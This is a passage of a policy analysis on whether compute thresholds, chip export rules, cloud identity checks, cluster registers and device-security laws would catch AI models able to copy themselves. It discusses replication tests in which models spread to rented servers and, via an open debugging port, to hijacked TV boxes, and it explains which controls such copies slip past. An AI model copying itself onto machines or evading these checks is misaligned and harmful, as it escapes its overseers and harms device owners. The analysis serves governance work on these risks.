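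A developer must also count the compute used to train any weights it starts from. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student began as Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the student's total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, almost none of it from the distillation.

Under a separate EU rule, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a set amount of compute. The threshold is usually a third of the original model's training compute, or a third of 10²⁵ operations if that figure is unknown and the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls below this level. DeepSeek's distillation into Qwen2.5-32B used roughly 1/900 of the compute needed to reach it. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to spread more effectively would almost certainly fall below it too.

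The California and New York laws set compute thresholds that count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Neither law mentions synthetic data or the training of a teacher model.

| | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | New York bill, 2025 | New York, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ and a cost above $100 million | 10²⁶ |
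| Later training of the same model | Counts | Counts | Not specified | Counts |
| Teacher's training compute | Excluded | Not mentioned | Not added, but a separate clause covers some students | Not mentioned |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The 2025 New York bill covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The final version dropped this provision, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

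The clause would have covered only some of the relevant models. Training the 27-billion-parameter example from scratch would cost about $6 million to $10 million at Palisade's prices, enough to qualify if its teacher was a frontier model. But a distillation like DeepSeek's, which starts from an existing model, would take about 900 GPU-hours and cost around $2,000. The bill also defined distillation as producing a student with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could have argued that a weaker student didn't count. And its duties applied only to companies that had already spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so an outsider who distilled one of their models would have had no duties under the bill.

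### Chips, clouds and clusters

Governments can also try to control the hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The October 2023 revision covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, because its arithmetic speed exceeded the limit. Nvidia then sold a slightly slower card in China, the RTX 4090 D, with the same 24 GB of memory. Speed matters a great deal to a company building a training cluster, but a single copy of a 27-billion-parameter model depends mainly on memory, so it would run almost equally well on either card.

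Export rules also do nothing about chips that buyers already have. Palisade's replicas ran on rented servers in four countries, and Zhou and Freeman's TV boxes contain low-cost processors that nobody would classify as AI chips.

Cloud companies could check who rents their hardware. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty wouldn't apply to a replica, which only runs a model and doesn't train one. The identity check might stop a replica, since every model that AISI tested in 2025 failed such a check. But a model that hijacks a server doesn't open an account, and a person launching a worm could pass the check or use a stolen identity.

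The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility.

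The ban would have stopped anyone from training the 27-billion-parameter example, which needs almost six times as much computation as the draft allows. None of the laws discussed above would require a risk assessment for it because of the compute used. But the ban would come too late for models whose weights are already public. A distillation that used 1.3 × 10²¹ operations would also fall below the monitoring threshold if inspectors counted only the new training.

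The table compares how these controls would affect copies of three sizes.

| Control | 5-trillion-parameter copy on 32 GPUs | 27-billion-parameter copy on one GPU | 26-billion-parameter copy on 15 TV boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Limit where such clusters exist | Little effect on GPUs already sold | None |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Could stop a copy that rents | Could stop a copy that rents | None |
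| Register of clusters above 16 H100s | Would list the host | Would list the host only if the GPU is part of a large cluster | None |

A register identifies places where a large copy could run, but someone still has to check what is running there. For a small copy, it would help most with rented data-centre GPUs, which often belong to clusters big enough to register, but it would not cover gaming cards in home computers. To include every machine that can run a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, a government would have to register millions of home computers. This would greatly intrude on people's privacy, and the government would have little chance of keeping the list accurate.

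### Do thresholds buy time?

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, distillation, tools and extra computation at run time can all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. Hooker gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the 2023 model Falcon 180B a year later. The smaller model used about a fifth as much training compute by the Commission's formula.

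In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend using compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. Regulators would then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what to do next. Even a crude filter can be useful if the most dangerous models are above the threshold.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that when training becomes more efficient, more people can afford a given capability, but the companies with the most computing power also use the improvement to build better models. Those companies should therefore develop a dangerous capability first. Governments can use the time before it spreads to prepare defences.

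The evidence on replication supports the predicted order, in which frontier models gain the ability before smaller ones, but suggests that the gap between them is short. Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model, did best in Palisade's tests. But Qwen3.6-27B, which had a smaller file to copy, apparently did better than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released only about six months before the results appeared.

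Epoch AI's estimate that models that run on gaming cards trail frontier models by 6 to 12 months supports the same conclusion, though the lag on long agent tasks may be nearer one to two years.

Whether that is enough depends on what has to happen in the meantime. A company can patch a server in days. New York's law will take effect 21 months after the date on the first version of its text. The EU has been slower still to adjust its threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 on an update, which it could make without new legislation. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to one. Even a two-year warning would leave many vulnerable TV boxes in use.

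Early warning also requires someone to test whether large models can copy themselves and to publish the results. The California law helps because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including loss of control. But it doesn't require a replication test, and company frameworks now give replication less weight than they once did.

Lowering the thresholds would not easily solve the problem. The smallest model that copied itself at Fudan, Qwen2.5-14B, took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, assuming it used the same 18 trillion tokens as the larger model in its family. To cover it, the EU would have to cut its threshold to less than a sixth of its current level, and the American states to about a sixtieth. The rules would then apply to training runs costing $2 million or $3 million, most of which produce models that pose no unusual danger.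 The thresholds would also have to keep falling as training methods improved.

France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU compute threshold to spare local companies, Bertuzzi reports, and tens of models were expected to cross the existing one in 2026. A higher threshold would leave small models further below it. Hooker's suggestion of a threshold that moves with the field has the same drawback, because the threshold would rise with the largest models. Hooker's proposed risk index, which combines compute with other measures, would be more useful, provided a high capability score alone could bring a small model under the rules.

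Hooker's criticism is therefore largely right for small models, and Heim and Koessler's defence doesn't contradict it. A compute threshold can identify the large models to check for early signs of replication, but not the small models that may later replicate.

### Controls that don't depend on compute

The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act include the model's autonomy, and the Act's preamble lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks to consider. A 27-billion-parameter model would probably not match the most advanced models in general ability, so the Commission would have to rely on its impact, which may be hard to show before a copy has caused any harm.

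California lawmakers narrowed their bill to exclude models below the compute threshold in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. In the law's findings, they acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving these models. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, but its task is to keep them focused on the frontier. A rule for small models would therefore probably need a new bill.

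The clearest opportunity to control an open-weight model comes before its release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Lawmakers could require a replication test for any general-purpose model above a modest size. Fifty one-hour runs on one GPU would cost about $70 to $125 at Palisade's prices, although building and checking the test would cost far more. The results would depend on the harness, as the dispute between Pan and colleagues and the AI companies showed, and a model that failed might pass after fine-tuning. Developers in countries without such a rule could also release models untested. Even so, a test would measure the relevant ability directly, and a developer could delay a release or warn device makers if the model did well.

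Model hubs such as Hugging Face are another possible point of control. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's site is its provider, so the duties fall on the developer, not the hub. Lawmakers could ask hubs to block unusual downloads, but this would not stop copies from passing the weights to each other. Strict identity checks for every download would burden millions of ordinary users.

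Security rules for connected devices work whatever the size of the model. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which will apply from December 2027, requires makers to sell products in a secure default configuration and provide security updates. A rule against leaving a debugging port open to anyone would have removed the route that the worm used in Zhou and Freeman's spread test. It would also protect against conventional botnets like Kimwolf, so governments could justify it without believing in self-copying AI. Enforcement would be difficult because many affected boxes are off-brand imports, and new rules don't repair the boxes people already own.

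The frontier AI bills before the US Congress in late 2026 raise the same problem of definition. A bill that covers models by training compute alone would leave out the 27-billion-parameter example, whatever powers it gave a regulator. If the bill also let the regulator act on a model's demonstrated ability to replicate, it could cover that model, but only while the developer had sole possession of the weights. Once a model runs on hijacked machines, no company is offering it, so a regulator with authority only over developers would have no one to give orders to.
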